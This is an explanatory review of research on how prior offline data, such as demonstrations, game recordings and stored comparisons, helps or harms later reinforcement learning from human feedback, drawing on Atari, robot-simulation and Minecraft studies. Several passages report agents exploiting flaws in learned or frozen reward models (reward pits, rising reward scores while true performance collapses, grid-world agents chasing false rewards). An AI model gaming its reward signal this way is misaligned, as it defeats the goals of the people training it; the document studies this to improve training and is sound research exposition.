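# When prior offline data helps or harms later learning from human feedback

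## How stored data enters learning from human feedback, and how its effect is measured

Learning from human feedback is a way of training AI systems in which people compare, correct or demonstrate behaviour and the system adjusts to their judgements. Developers use it for goals that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, such as a helpful answer or a natural-looking walk. The main drawback is the human time it takes. One choice between two clips of behaviour carries at most one bit of information, and *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) estimates that a person provides a few hundred bits per hour. Developers therefore often begin with data they already have, such as recordings, demonstrations, text or old comparisons. Prior data is data that exists before the feedback stage begins. The feedback stage is the later period,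 in which people respond to what the learner currently does.

An apprentice baker goes through the same two stages. For a month, the apprentice works alone from the bakery's old notebooks, which are the prior data. Then, on each of thirty mornings, the owner tastes two of the apprentice's loaves and points to the better one. These thirty tastings are the feedback budget. A second apprentice, the scratch baseline, gets the same number of tastings but never sees the notebooks. The value of the notebooks is the difference in quality between the two apprentices' bread at the end. If the first apprentice's bread is worse, the notebooks have caused negative transfer.

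### Policies, rewards and comparisons

A policy is a learner's rule for choosing actions. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, write it as π(a|s), the probability of taking action a in situation s. For a game agent, the situation is the screen and the action is a joystick move, while for a language model they are the prompt and the whole answer. A reward is a number that scores a step of behaviour. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase its total reward, called the return.

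Behaviour cloning uses prior data without rewards. The developer treats each action in the demonstrations as the correct response to its situation and trains the policy to predict it. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this is closely related to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on prompts paired with expert-written answers. A policy that only imitates cannot get much better than the people it copies. Human comparisons of its outputs can improve it further, because judging an output takes less skill than producing one.

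A preference comparison is a person's judgement of which of two behaviours is better. A reward model is a network that developers train on many such judgements until its scores agree with them. The link between scores and judgements is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R_A) / [exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)]

Here R_A and R_B are the total scores of the two behaviours. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. Then exp(2) is 7.39, exp(1) is 2.72, and the predicted probability that a person picks A is 7.39/10.11, or about 73%. Training penalises the network by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if the person picks B, and the larger penalty changes the network's scores more. A mistaken label on an easy pair therefore causes a large change in the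 wrong direction. The predicted probability depends only on the gap between scores, so scores of 102 and 101 also give 73%, and comparisons alone cannot determine the absolute level of the reward.

When developers train a language model on these scores, they usually add a Kullback-Leibler (KL) penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, typically the model produced by supervised fine-tuning. Chi and colleagues give a closed-form solution in which the new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times exp(reward/β), where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a reference model gives a good answer 20% of the time and a poor one 80%, and the good answer scores one point higher. The good answer's probability rises to 40% when β is 1 and above 99.9% when β is 0.1. But an answer that had probability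 zero under the reference stays at zero whatever its reward, so the data behind the reference model continues to influence the policy throughout the feedback stage.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. Solving the same equation for the reward gives β times the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and under the reference policy, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' rewards, so that term cancels when both answers are to the same prompt. The developer can then train the policy directly on the comparisons, raising the chosen answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, with both measured against the reference policy.

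### Where prior data can act

The most obvious way for stored data to enter learning is through the policy's starting weights. A policy cloned from that data already behaves recognisably when feedback begins, which helps the people giving feedback as well as the learner. Ibarz and colleagues observe that an agent exploring at random produces clips with little variety, so the person comparing them can convey very little information.

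Prior data can also be used to pretrain the reward model. Old comparisons can be used directly, and even unlabelled recordings can be used. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) pretrain a reward model on random movements, which they label with the lowest possible reward.

A third route is the replay buffer, the pool of stored experience from which many learners draw their training examples. Ibarz and colleagues kept the expert's moves in this pool permanently, while the agent's own oldest moves dropped out as the pool filled. Data that the learner keeps replaying continues to shape the policy, whereas later training can overwrite a starting point. *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL* (2025) lists two other routes: a cloning term added to the training objective, and reusable skills extracted from old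 recordings.

In more theoretical work, prior data either shifts the probabilities the learner assigns to hypotheses about what is good or shortens the list of policies it will consider. If misleading data makes a correct hypothesis seem unlikely, enough human feedback can still correct the learner. But if the data removes a good policy from the list, the learner will never try that policy and get the feedback that would reveal the mistake.

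### Speed, final performance and regret

Most of the measures that apply here come from research on transfer between tasks. *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Taylor and Stone, 2009) describes the jumpstart (the advantage before any learning on the new task), the final performance, the area under the learning curve, and the time needed to reach a chosen threshold. In learning from human feedback, the natural unit of time is the label, so the last measure becomes the number of labels needed to reach the threshold. A method that needs few labels is called sample efficient.

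These measures can conflict, as in this invented example. A robot arm learns to stack cups, and each entry gives its success rate after a given number of human labels.

| Labels used | 0 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With prior data | 40% | 60% | 68% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Scratch baseline | 0% | 20% | 45% | 65% | 80% | 85% |

With prior data, the learner has a jumpstart of 40 points over the baseline trained from scratch. It reaches a 60% threshold with 100 labels, while the baseline needs nearly 300. The area under its learning curve is also larger, with an average height of about 65% against 50% for the baseline when the points are joined with straight lines. But its final performance is 15 points lower, and it never reaches an 80% threshold.

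Which method has the larger area under its learning curve also depends on when the researcher stops. If both curves stay flat after 500 labels, the scratch baseline's area becomes the larger one at about 970 labels. Taylor and Stone give a similar warning about total reward, and they recommend reporting several measures because a method can do better on some and worse on others.

Regret is the total reward lost during learning by not acting optimally from the start. Chi and colleagues define it as the value of the best policy minus the value of the policy the learner used, summed over episodes. If the robot arm makes one attempt per label and a perfect policy would never drop a cup, the regret over 500 labels is about 177 failures with prior data and 248 without. In this case, regret equals the area above the learning curve. The two differ when researchers pause training and test the policy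 with exploration switched off, as Muslimani and Taylor do, because the resulting curve leaves out the mistakes the learner made while exploring, which may matter most for a robot near people.

In practice, models that lead early sometimes finish worse. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025), language models trained for eight passes over their supervised examples scored higher at first than models trained for two, but ended visibly worse after reinforcement learning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) reports a related effect on a card game, where reinforcement learning after overly long supervised training could not restore the model's lost ability to handle unfamiliar versions of the game. Both papers compare longer supervised training with shorter, so neither shows negative transfer relative to a model trained from scratch. Both also used automatic rewards instead of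 human judgements. The results do show that a good score after supervised training is a poor guide to how long that training should run.

The measured benefit of prior data also depends on whether a study counts the effort of collecting it. Taylor and Stone distinguish studies that ignore the effort spent on the first stage from studies that count it, and *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020) calls these settings weak and strong transfer, respectively. Ignoring that effort is reasonable for old logs already on a server, but much less so for demonstrations that an expert spent ten hours recording for the project. In that case, the baseline trained from scratch should get ten more hours of feedback, or the comparison overstates the benefit of the demonstrations.

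### What a fair test needs

Comparing agents trained with prior data and feedback against a baseline trained on feedback alone isolates the effect of the prior data, provided both get the same amount of feedback. Otherwise, the extra labels may explain the gain. A baseline trained only on the prior data is just as necessary, because it shows whether the feedback added anything. Ibarz and colleagues ran both baselines, training some agents on comparisons without demonstrations and others on demonstrations without comparisons.

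*The Three Regimes of Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the prior-data-only baseline more precise by separating the average return recorded in the dataset from the return of the policy trained on it, which may be higher or lower. It then splits later performance into the level the prior data supplied, how much of that level the learner preserves, and how much it adds. Transfer is negative only when the learner does worse than the scratch baseline, which can happen even if it improves steadily and doesn't necessarily happen if it falls below its own starting point.

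Some experiments give the prior data to every competing method. Muslimani and Taylor, for example, gave the same low-quality recordings to the rival algorithms that learn from human feedback. This is a stricter test of their method, but it compares ways of using the data and doesn't show whether having the data is better than not having it.

Identical set-ups can produce very different results because training starts from random network weights. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026), a simulated four-legged robot learning from labels with 10% random errors reached an average return of 575 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 270. With that much variation, one could learn almost nothing from a single run. Muslimani and Taylor also used five seeds (separate runs with different random starting conditions) and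 tested whether the differences were statistically significant, but five runs are still few when results vary as widely as the robot's did.

Most experiments use a simulated teacher, a program that computes its feedback from a known true reward. It is cheap and lets researchers repeat an experiment dozens of times, but how well it substitutes for a person varies. On the robot tasks in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), human labels were between half as efficient and equally as efficient as simulated ones, except on one task where they were better, apparently because people were told to prefer a robot that stood upright. The human results came from single runs.

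Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, compared human and synthetic labels more carefully. They had 50 people label each pair of clips, took the majority choice, and trained simulated walkers to stand, walk and run on 1,000 such labels per task. They scored each policy as a fraction of what the same algorithm achieves with the true reward. After the first round of feedback, policies trained on human labels scored higher than those trained on synthetic labels (0.87 against 0.69 for walking). The two then scored about the same until the last round, when the policies trained on human labels scored lower (0.61 against 0.96 for standing, and 0.80 against 0.91 for walking). Metcalf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of telling good behaviours apart once they all resemble the target.

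That pattern is a problem for research on prior data because a pretrained learner skips the clumsy early phase, where people judge accurately, and gets its feedback in the later phase, where they judge poorly. If the pattern holds beyond these three tasks, simulated teachers will tend to overstate the benefit of pretraining. The error may not always be in that direction, however. In *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (2023), one of the competing methods did much worse with a scripted teacher than with human labels.

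Tests with people are nonetheless far from routine. Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies from 2012 to 2024 and found that fewer than half had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors. Their list has 22 entries with such participants and 23 without, but one 2023 paper appears in both groups, so "about half" is safer. Of the studies that involved people, only 41% included non-experts, and none described its participants in enough detail to judge whom the results apply to. The participant counts it lists range from 4 to 143. The survey excluded work on language models, purely theoretical papers and unpublished preprints.

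### Noise, bias, poor behaviour and missing behaviour

The bakery's notebooks could be flawed in several ways. Smudges may have turned some 3s into 8s. The old oven may have run hot, making every recorded baking time too short for the new one. The recipes may be accurate records of mediocre bread. The notebooks may also have no rye recipes because the bakery never made rye. Each flaw needs a different remedy, but studies that describe data only as "noisy" often don't distinguish between them.

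Random noise consists of errors that point in no consistent direction. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, imitates it by flipping a simulated teacher's answer with a fixed probability. If that probability is 20% and the flips are independent, a majority vote of five labels on the same pair is right 94% of the time. Collecting more data can therefore correct for random noise, but it requires more labeling.

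More data of the same kind does not correct systematic bias. The same benchmark includes a short-sighted teacher who gives more weight to the end of a clip. Suppose two clips last ten steps each, and this teacher gives each step 0.9 times the weight of the next. Clip A earns one point in each of its first six steps, and clip B earns one in each of its last five. A is better by 6 points to 5, but the teacher scores A at 3.1 and B at 4.1, and so prefers B. A thousand more labels from this teacher would only strengthen the reward model's incorrect preference for B.

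Real errors often fall between these two. People make more mistakes on some pairs than on others. Researchers usually measure robustness by how quickly performance drops as they add more errors. With purely random errors, the simulated walker's return was 848, 633, 363 and 120 at error rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%. To test the effect of such uneven errors, Li and colleagues then added the same number of errors to chosen pairs, such as pairs of similar clips or pairs on which the reward model was unsure. The learning algorithm they used has a filter for random mistakes. At the 10% rate, the targeted errors did more damage than random ones in 20 of 24 comparisons across three robots.

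Labeling errors did less harm when they fell on pairs of clips with nearly identical movements. With 40% of labels wrong in this way, the walker reached 360, three times its score under random errors, since confusing two similar clips does little harm. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model acting as teacher got 46% of its labels wrong, mostly on near-identical images, yet the learner reached a return of −201, compared with −2,237 under random errors at the same rate. An error rate alone therefore describes a set of comparisons poorly, whether they come from the feedback stage or from stored data.

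Low-quality behaviour is a different problem from inaccurate data, because the record of bad behaviour can be accurate. Cloning an accurate log of a robot flailing at random produces a robot that flails, but a learner that knows the behaviour is bad can use the same log to learn what to avoid. The data's value therefore depends on whether anyone has labelled its quality and on where it enters the learning process.

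The missing rye is a failure of coverage, which is how well a dataset contains the behaviour that a good policy would produce. Chi and colleagues measure coverage by dividing the share of time the best policy spends on each combination of situation and action by that combination's share of the dataset, then taking the largest ratio. A value of 1 means the data matches the best policy's behaviour. If that policy spends 10% of its time on an action that makes up 0.1% of the data, the ratio is at least 100, and if the action never appears, the ratio is infinite. Leaving bad behaviour out of the dataset doesn't worsen coverage, because the ratio concerns only what a good policy would do. Coverage is also distinct from quality. A thousand flawless demonstrations of picking up an upright cup contain nothing about a cup on its side, while a log of random movements may include the one that rights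 it.

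## Demonstrations before preference comparisons in nine Atari games

Missing behaviour is also a problem in the feedback stage, because an agent exploring at random gives annotators little to compare. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player must climb down ladders and jump over a rolling skull to reach a key before scoring any points. An agent pressing buttons at random almost never reaches the key. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues, a team from DeepMind and OpenAI, tried to solve this problem by training agents first on recordings of a skilled player and then on comparisons. Brown, Ek and Mullins still called this order the standard approach in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025).

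### From recordings to the joint loop

The researchers hid the score from the agents with a black patch and withheld the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game. Everything an agent learned about its goal therefore came from demonstrations and comparisons.

An expert game tester recorded between three and nine plays of each game. At 15 frames a second, the recordings came to about 12 minutes for Breakout and 84 minutes for Q\*bert. The agent then trained on 20,000 small batches of these recorded moves, learning to choose the same moves as the expert.

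Next, the cloned policy played the game, and the researchers drew 500 random pairs of 1.7-second clips from its play. For each pair, the annotator chose the better clip, called the two equal, or said that they could not be compared. The researchers discarded the pairs that could not be compared and trained the first version of the reward model on the remaining judgements.

The agent then did a second, longer round of pretraining on the recordings, with 60,000 batches. The first round had taught it which moves to copy, but the reward model was still untrained then and gave every screen a small random score. By the second round the reward model had been trained, so the agent could also start to learn how much reward the expert's moves led to.

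The main loop then ran for 500 rounds. In each round, the agent played 100,000 steps and trained on the reward model's scores. The annotator labelled new pairs of clips from that play, and the reward model trained on all the labels collected so far. The rate of label requests fell to about an eleventh of its initial level by the end.

### The margin loss and the permanent recordings

The agent used deep Q-learning, in which a network estimates each action's Q-value, the total future reward expected after taking it. The agent usually picks the action with the highest Q-value. These values are hard to learn from recordings, which only show the results of actions the expert took. If the expert moved left, the recording doesn't show what would have happened after a jump, and the Q-value for jumping is a guess. Q-learning builds each estimate from the highest estimate at the next step, so one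 inflated guess can spread to many earlier steps.

Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, dealt with this by adding a margin loss, and Ibarz and colleagues adopted their algorithm. For a recorded situation s in which the expert took action a_E, the loss is

max over a of [Q(s, a) + m(a)] − Q(s, a_E)

where m(a) is zero for the expert's action and a fixed margin for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1, the expert moved left, and the network values left at 5 and jumping at 5.5. The largest term in the brackets is 6.5, so the loss is 1.5. Training pushes the two values in opposite directions until left leads by at least 1, and then the loss is zero. The formula takes no account of whether moving left was a good idea.

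The margin loss applies only to recorded moves, so it stops working if the recordings leave the replay buffer. This is one reason to keep them there permanently. Another is that, in the hardest exploration games, Hester and colleagues found that their agent drew on the demonstrations more often as training went on, because it kept reaching new screens where the expert's moves became useful. An older method, which filled the buffer with demonstrations at the start but did no pretraining and later let them drop out, did worse in both games where they compared the two.

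The buffer stored the expert's moves without rewards, and the current reward model scored them each time the agent trained on them. Later comparisons could therefore change how much reward the agent associated with an old demonstration, but the margin loss favoured the expert's moves throughout training, regardless of those comparisons.

### Four set-ups and four label budgets

Ibarz and colleagues took six games from earlier work and added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye because they are hard to explore. They compared four set-ups: imitation alone, comparisons alone (the scratch baseline), demonstrations followed by comparisons, and the same combination with extra labels that a program generated from the demonstrations.

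Each set-up except imitation had budgets of 6,800, 3,400, 1,700 and 1,133 labels. At the paper's rate of 750 labels an hour, the largest budget takes about nine hours and the smallest an hour and a half. A simulated teacher gave most of the labels. Contractors with no background in reinforcement learning labelled clips for the third set-up, at the two largest budgets. Agents trained for 50 million steps, and the researchers ran each experiment with the simulated teacher three times.

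The table gives scores with 6,800 simulated labels. The combined column includes the automatic labels, and the last column shows how Hester and colleagues' algorithm performed with access to the true score.

| Game | Demonstrator's average | Comparisons only | Demonstrations and comparisons | Demonstrations and true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beamrider | 16,204 | 3,000 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 100 | 85 | 310 |
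| Enduro | 641 | 1,600 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | no gain from more labels | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | no progress | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | no progress | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Q\*bert | 89,210 | 5,800 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 1,000 | 500 | 12,400 |

The comparison with the last column is unfair because that agent received the reward at every step. The 6,800 comparisons covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1% of an agent's experience.

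### Where the demonstrations helped

Demonstrations made the largest difference in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Private Eye and Q\*bert. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, agents trained on comparisons alone made no progress. In Q\*bert, agents with demonstrations and the smallest label budget outperformed agents with no demonstrations and the largest budget, which was six times as large.

Ibarz and colleagues attribute this to exploration. The demonstrations take the agent to parts of the game that it would not find by itself, which gives the annotator something worth comparing. Earlier work by Hester and colleagues supports this explanation. Their agent learned from the true game score, and demonstrations still helped it outperform an algorithm designed for exploration in four of the six hardest games on which both had results. The demonstrations must therefore have supplied something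 other than information about what counts as good play.

Human annotators tried but failed to provide the same guidance through their comparisons. They tended to prefer clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. This created "reward pits", the paper's term for places where the agent kept repeating a fruitless movement because the reward model had learned to score it highly.

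The result for Q\*bert depends partly on the baseline. The 2017 method in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, which used a different reinforcement learning algorithm, scored 13,000 on this game with 5,500 labels and no demonstrations, close to the 14,000 in the table. It was not a better method in general, since it scored only 5,000 with 3,300 labels and scored zero on Enduro. But some of the advantage of demonstrations in Q\*bert may come from making up for a learner that does badly there without them.

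Performance improved significantly with only 20% of the demonstrations, typically a single play of the game. With 50%, scores were similar to those with the full set. This fits the exploration account, since one recording can show the way to the key and more recordings of the same route add little.

Demonstrations also saved human time, even after counting the time spent recording them. The paper estimates that they typically halved the time needed to reach a given level of performance. Halving the largest label budget saves about four and a half hours, while the recordings averaged about 37 minutes per game. This calculation excludes any time the tester spent getting good at the games.

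### Where they made no difference, and where they did harm

In Beamrider, Breakout and Pong, demonstrations had no significant effect when the researchers used them only for imitation. Simulated comparisons were enough to master Pong in every set-up, even with the fewest labels. The differences between label budgets were noisy. Without demonstrations, agents scored higher on Beamrider and Q\*bert with 3,400 labels than with 6,800, so small differences in the table are weak evidence.

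In Seaquest, the agents performed very poorly even though the demonstrator was excellent, averaging 74,374 points. The player steers a submarine that must surface for air. Since the agent never learned when a game had ended, running out of air brought only a small penalty, which the agent could more than offset by staying underwater and shooting. The comparisons also did not show how much more a rescue was worth than a hit. The demonstrations did not correct either problem and may have lowered the score slightly.

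Enduro, a racing game, is the one clear case of negative transfer. The demonstrator averaged 641 points and never scored above 803, while agents trained on comparisons alone reached 1,600. Adding demonstrations and automatic labels lowered the score to 1,200. More labels improved the agents only when they had no demonstrations. With demonstrations, the comparisons rewarded faster driving while the margin loss still favoured the slower demonstrator's moves.

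In a further test that supports that explanation, the researchers phased out the margin loss during training, so that the expert's moves shaped only the early part of learning. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the expert's guidance late in training. No single schedule suited all the games, and choosing one in advance would require knowing whether the agent would outperform the expert.

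A weak demonstrator does not always cause harm, though. The tester lost at Pong by an average of eight points, but the agents still learned to win by 19. The preference comparisons in Pong were probably informative enough to make up for the poor demonstrations.

### Automatic labels and the damage in Private Eye

In the fourth set-up, a program paired each of the 1,000 clips in the initial comparisons with a random clip from the demonstrations and recorded the demonstration clip as better. This added 1,000 labels to the full budget without any work by the annotator. These labels improved scores in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

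Those games rarely give points, so most pairs of short clips contain none, and the simulated teacher rates the two clips as equal. An automatic label always marks one clip as better, so the reward model can learn from it that the screens an expert reaches are better than those where a beginner gets stuck, even when neither clip shows scoring.

Automatic labels were most needed in Private Eye, the only game in which demonstrations followed by ordinary comparisons did worse than imitation alone. Imitation is hard to beat in this game, since even an agent with access to the true score reached only 42,500, compared with the demonstrator's 72,415. Comparisons convey very little about the game because most pairs are uninformative and a label cannot express the size of a reward. Some rewards are worth 10 points and others 25,000, but a clip with either is just labelled better than a clip with no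 reward. The agent probably gave up good imitation to maximise a poor estimate of the reward. With automatic labels, it reached 52,000.

In Breakout, the automatic labels lowered the score. Good players dig a tunnel through the wall of bricks so that the ball bounces behind it, but the tester never did. The labels were therefore systematically biased towards a style of play that the agent needed to abandon.

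Pairing demonstrations with weaker play makes such labels more reliable. Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, trained reward models on pairs in which the demonstration was always labelled better than random behaviour, and found that this worked better than pairing demonstrations with other imperfect play. Even a mediocre demonstration is usually better than random behaviour, so few of these labels will be wrong. But they also give less information about what distinguishes good play from mediocre play, which the feedback stage then has to supply.

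### Human annotators and wrong labels

Human labels beat simulated ones only in Beamrider. The two did about equally well in most games, but human labels were clearly worse in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong, partly because people had a different goal in mind. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game has no penalty for dying, and the agent became passive.

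The contractors also made plain mistakes on 5% to 10% of pairs. To measure the effect, Ibarz and colleagues trained agents with demonstrations and 6,800 simulated labels, some of them deliberately wrong. Error rates in the human range did little damage in most games but a considerable amount in Montezuma's Revenge. Few pairs in that game are informative, so a handful of wrong labels can probably cancel much of the benefit of the correct ones.

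The reward model was partly protected against such errors because its training formula assumed a 10% chance that the annotator had answered at random. This kept every predicted probability between 5% and 95%, so the penalty for a single label could never exceed 3.0, even when the model had strongly predicted the opposite answer. The formula used the same 10% for every annotator, whereas later methods estimate each annotator's competence.

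### Reusing a finished reward model

A trained reward model is a kind of prior data, since it stores the results of thousands of old comparisons. Ibarz and colleagues tested whether it could replace new feedback. They froze the reward model from the best run in each game and used it to train a new agent from scratch, with no further labels.

The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than the agents that had trained alongside the reward model, even though its reward model was fully trained from the first step. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse. The reward model's scores kept rising while the true score collapsed, because the agent had found behaviour that the model mistakenly rated highly. Because the model was frozen, the agent could keep exploiting this error. In the original loop, the annotator would soon have seen clips of this behaviour, and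 the resulting labels would have corrected the model.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) followed up on this half-page experiment five years later, using a simulated running robot. It varied how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training made the first agent better, but the reward models from those runs were worse at training new agents.

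The stored comparisons suggested why. When the first agent trained for a million steps, they ranged from poor to good running. When it trained for eight million, nearly all of them showed good running, so the reward model had little information about how an untrained agent should improve. Comparisons of a policy cloned from good demonstrations may have the same gap, though McKinney and colleagues did not test demonstrations.

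They also found a partial remedy in a small grid world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The first agents rarely left that room, and single reward networks sometimes gave very high scores to places outside it that appeared in few comparisons. New agents trained on those networks often pursued these false rewards and earned almost nothing. Averaging five networks made the false rewards smaller, and every new agent then did at least as well as its predecessor.

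Stored rewards do not always fail in this way. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, a 2025 paper on correcting flawed reward functions with human preferences, found that most repaired functions could train new agents, even for longer than the original training. In the one exception, a glucose-monitoring task, performance got worse when training ran for many more steps than the repair had used. The same problem arises on a much larger scale when language models are trained with old reward models.

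### Prior data that did not fit

Ibarz and colleagues also thought a reward model that already recognised shapes would need fewer labels to learn what matters on the screen. They reused convolutional layers, which detect visual patterns, from a model trained on CIFAR, a collection of small photographs. They also tried layers with random weights. The gains were slight and appeared in only a few games. Copying convolutional layers from the agent's own policy, which had been trained on the game's images, made training unstable.

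Prior data sometimes has to match the learner's own experience very closely. At one point, the black patch over the score was accidentally in a slightly different position in the recordings than in the agent's view, which reduced scores to zero in the games that depended on demonstrations. Adding noise and regularisation to make the agent less sensitive to such differences hurt performance significantly.

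### Poor demonstrations, rankings and joint training

The harm in Enduro came from treating a mediocre player as an expert. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) avoided this by ranking 12 recordings of partially trained agents from worst to best. Their method, T-REX, trained a reward model to give higher total reward to the better recordings. A new agent then trained on that reward, without a feedback stage. If the reward model has learned what makes one recording better than another, it may also give higher total reward to play that is better than all 12.

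This worked in seven of eight Atari games, where the new agent beat the best recording it had learned from. In Enduro it scored 587, compared with 84 for the best recording. In Q\*bert it scored 32,346 after learning from recordings that never exceeded 800 points. That is more than twice the score in the table above, but the comparison is rough because the two methods used different reinforcement learning algorithms. Ranking 12 recordings takes at most 66 comparisons, far fewer than the thousands in the 2018 experiments.

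T-REX scored zero in Hero, and also in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from recordings of novice human players. The paper attributes this to the complexity of such games and a reward model that extrapolated poorly. Difficulty exploring may also have contributed, because T-REX uses recordings only to train the reward model, not to teach the agent which moves to make. T-REX also needs reasonably accurate rankings. When online workers ranked the Enduro recordings, they ordered only 59% of pairs correctly, and the agent scored almost nothing.

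In 2025, Brown, Ek and Mullins proposed LEOPARD, which combines ranked demonstrations with comparisons throughout training. It treats each demonstration as better than anything the agent has done so far, which extends the automatic labels used in 2018 to the whole run. The researchers tested it on four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, against a method that first learns a reward from demonstrations and then adjusts it with comparisons. The table shows final rewards, using the best setting found for the older methods.

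| Task | LEOPARD, comparisons only | LEOPARD, both | Older method, demonstrations only | Older method, demonstrations then comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,960 | 5,650 | 1,790 | 1,540 |
| Cliff Walking | −252 | 670 | 849 | 1 |
| Lunar Lander | −163 | −140 | −159 | −1,720 |
| Ant | 1,510 | 2,630 | 1,780 | −766 |

The agents that learned from both demonstrations and comparisons got half as many of each, so the test is reasonably fair. With LEOPARD, replacing half the comparisons with demonstrations helped most in Cliff Walking, where rewards are rare, and made no clear difference in Half Cheetah or Lunar Lander. The pattern was much the same in the Atari games. With the older sequence, adding comparisons after demonstrations gave worse results than demonstrations alone in three tasks and made no clear difference in Half Cheetah. That sequence resembles the 2018 protocol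 in its order but lacks its permanent replay of the expert's moves. The 2025 paper suggests that the sequence may fail because the reward model forgets what it learned only from the demonstrations.

LEOPARD's demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward, so these experiments did not test the effect of a bad demonstrator. *MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in small grid worlds. Its method infers one reward function from several kinds of feedback at once, in this case 64 comparisons, 64 ratings, 256 emergency stops and a single demonstration. Agents kept at least 90% of their normal performance when the comparisons, the ratings or the stops were corrupted, but performance fell to between 38% and 50% when nearly random movement replaced the demonstration.

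Corrupting all four kinds of feedback together did about as much damage as corrupting that one demonstration. All of this feedback was simulated, and the tasks were tiny. But the cause was the same as in Enduro. The formula for interpreting demonstrations still treated the demonstrator as close to perfect, and hundreds of sound judgements did not make up for that mistake.

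## Game agents pretrained on recordings of human play

The demonstrations in the Atari experiments came from a skilled player of the same game the agent had to learn. Recordings of ordinary play, good and bad, are far more plentiful, but few show which keys the players pressed. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, an OpenAI project, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) found a way around this problem for Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and turn them into tools and buildings.

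### Recovering the missing key presses

Behaviour cloning requires a record of the player's action at every frame. The researchers first had contractors play Minecraft while software recorded their screens, keys and mouse movements, which produced 1,962 hours of labelled play. They used this data to train an inverse dynamics model, a network that predicts the action at each moment in a stretch of video.

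Inferring which keys a player pressed is easier than playing, because the inverse dynamics model can use what happened next. If an inventory screen appears, the player must have just pressed the key that opens it. A policy uses only the past and has to predict what a player would want to do. On recordings kept out of training, the inverse dynamics model got 90.6% of key presses right.

Web searches found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. A filter trained on 8,800 hand-labelled images removed footage with logos, players' faces or the wrong game mode, which left about 70,000 hours. The inverse dynamics model inferred the players' actions from this footage, and a policy with half a billion parameters learned to copy them.

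This approach took little human labour. Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on smaller amounts of contractor data, then used the models' labels to train new policies by behavioural cloning. The policies hardly improved beyond 100 hours of contractor data. They estimate that enough contractor play would cost about $2,000.

### Later training with and without the recordings

Before further training, the pretrained agent played poorly. In an hour it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables, the workbenches that most tools require, while the contractors made 5.44. Pretraining did help later training. After the agent was trained further to imitate recordings of contractors building houses, it produced 59 times as many wooden planks as before and began to make stone tools. An agent trained only on the house recordings did far worse, and agents made stone tools only when pretraining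 had used the full 70,000 hours.

Without fine-tuning, the agent's play stopped improving about a third of the way through pretraining, but versions from later in pretraining still did better after fine-tuning. A test straight after pretraining would not have shown much of this benefit.

Baker and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach agents to make a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes, a task that usually takes a proficient player more than twenty. A program rewarded the agents for each item they obtained along the way.

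| Starting point | Final reward | Furthest progress |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | almost none | a few sticks, no reliable supply of logs |
| Pretrained on web video | about 13 | iron ore and furnaces |
| Pretrained, then cloned on early-game video | 25 | a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of episodes |

The agent with random weights had almost no chance of getting started, because cutting one log takes 60 attack presses in a row. An agent that presses the button half the time succeeds about once in a billion billion attempts. Human players who were trying for the pickaxe got it in 12% of episodes.

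The early-game videos were a subset of the same 70,000 hours, selected with search phrases such as "new world". Fine-tuning on them nearly doubled the final reward without adding any data. It had increased plank-making only about sixfold, much less than fine-tuning on the house recordings had, but in preliminary experiments it produced a better starting point for reinforcement learning.

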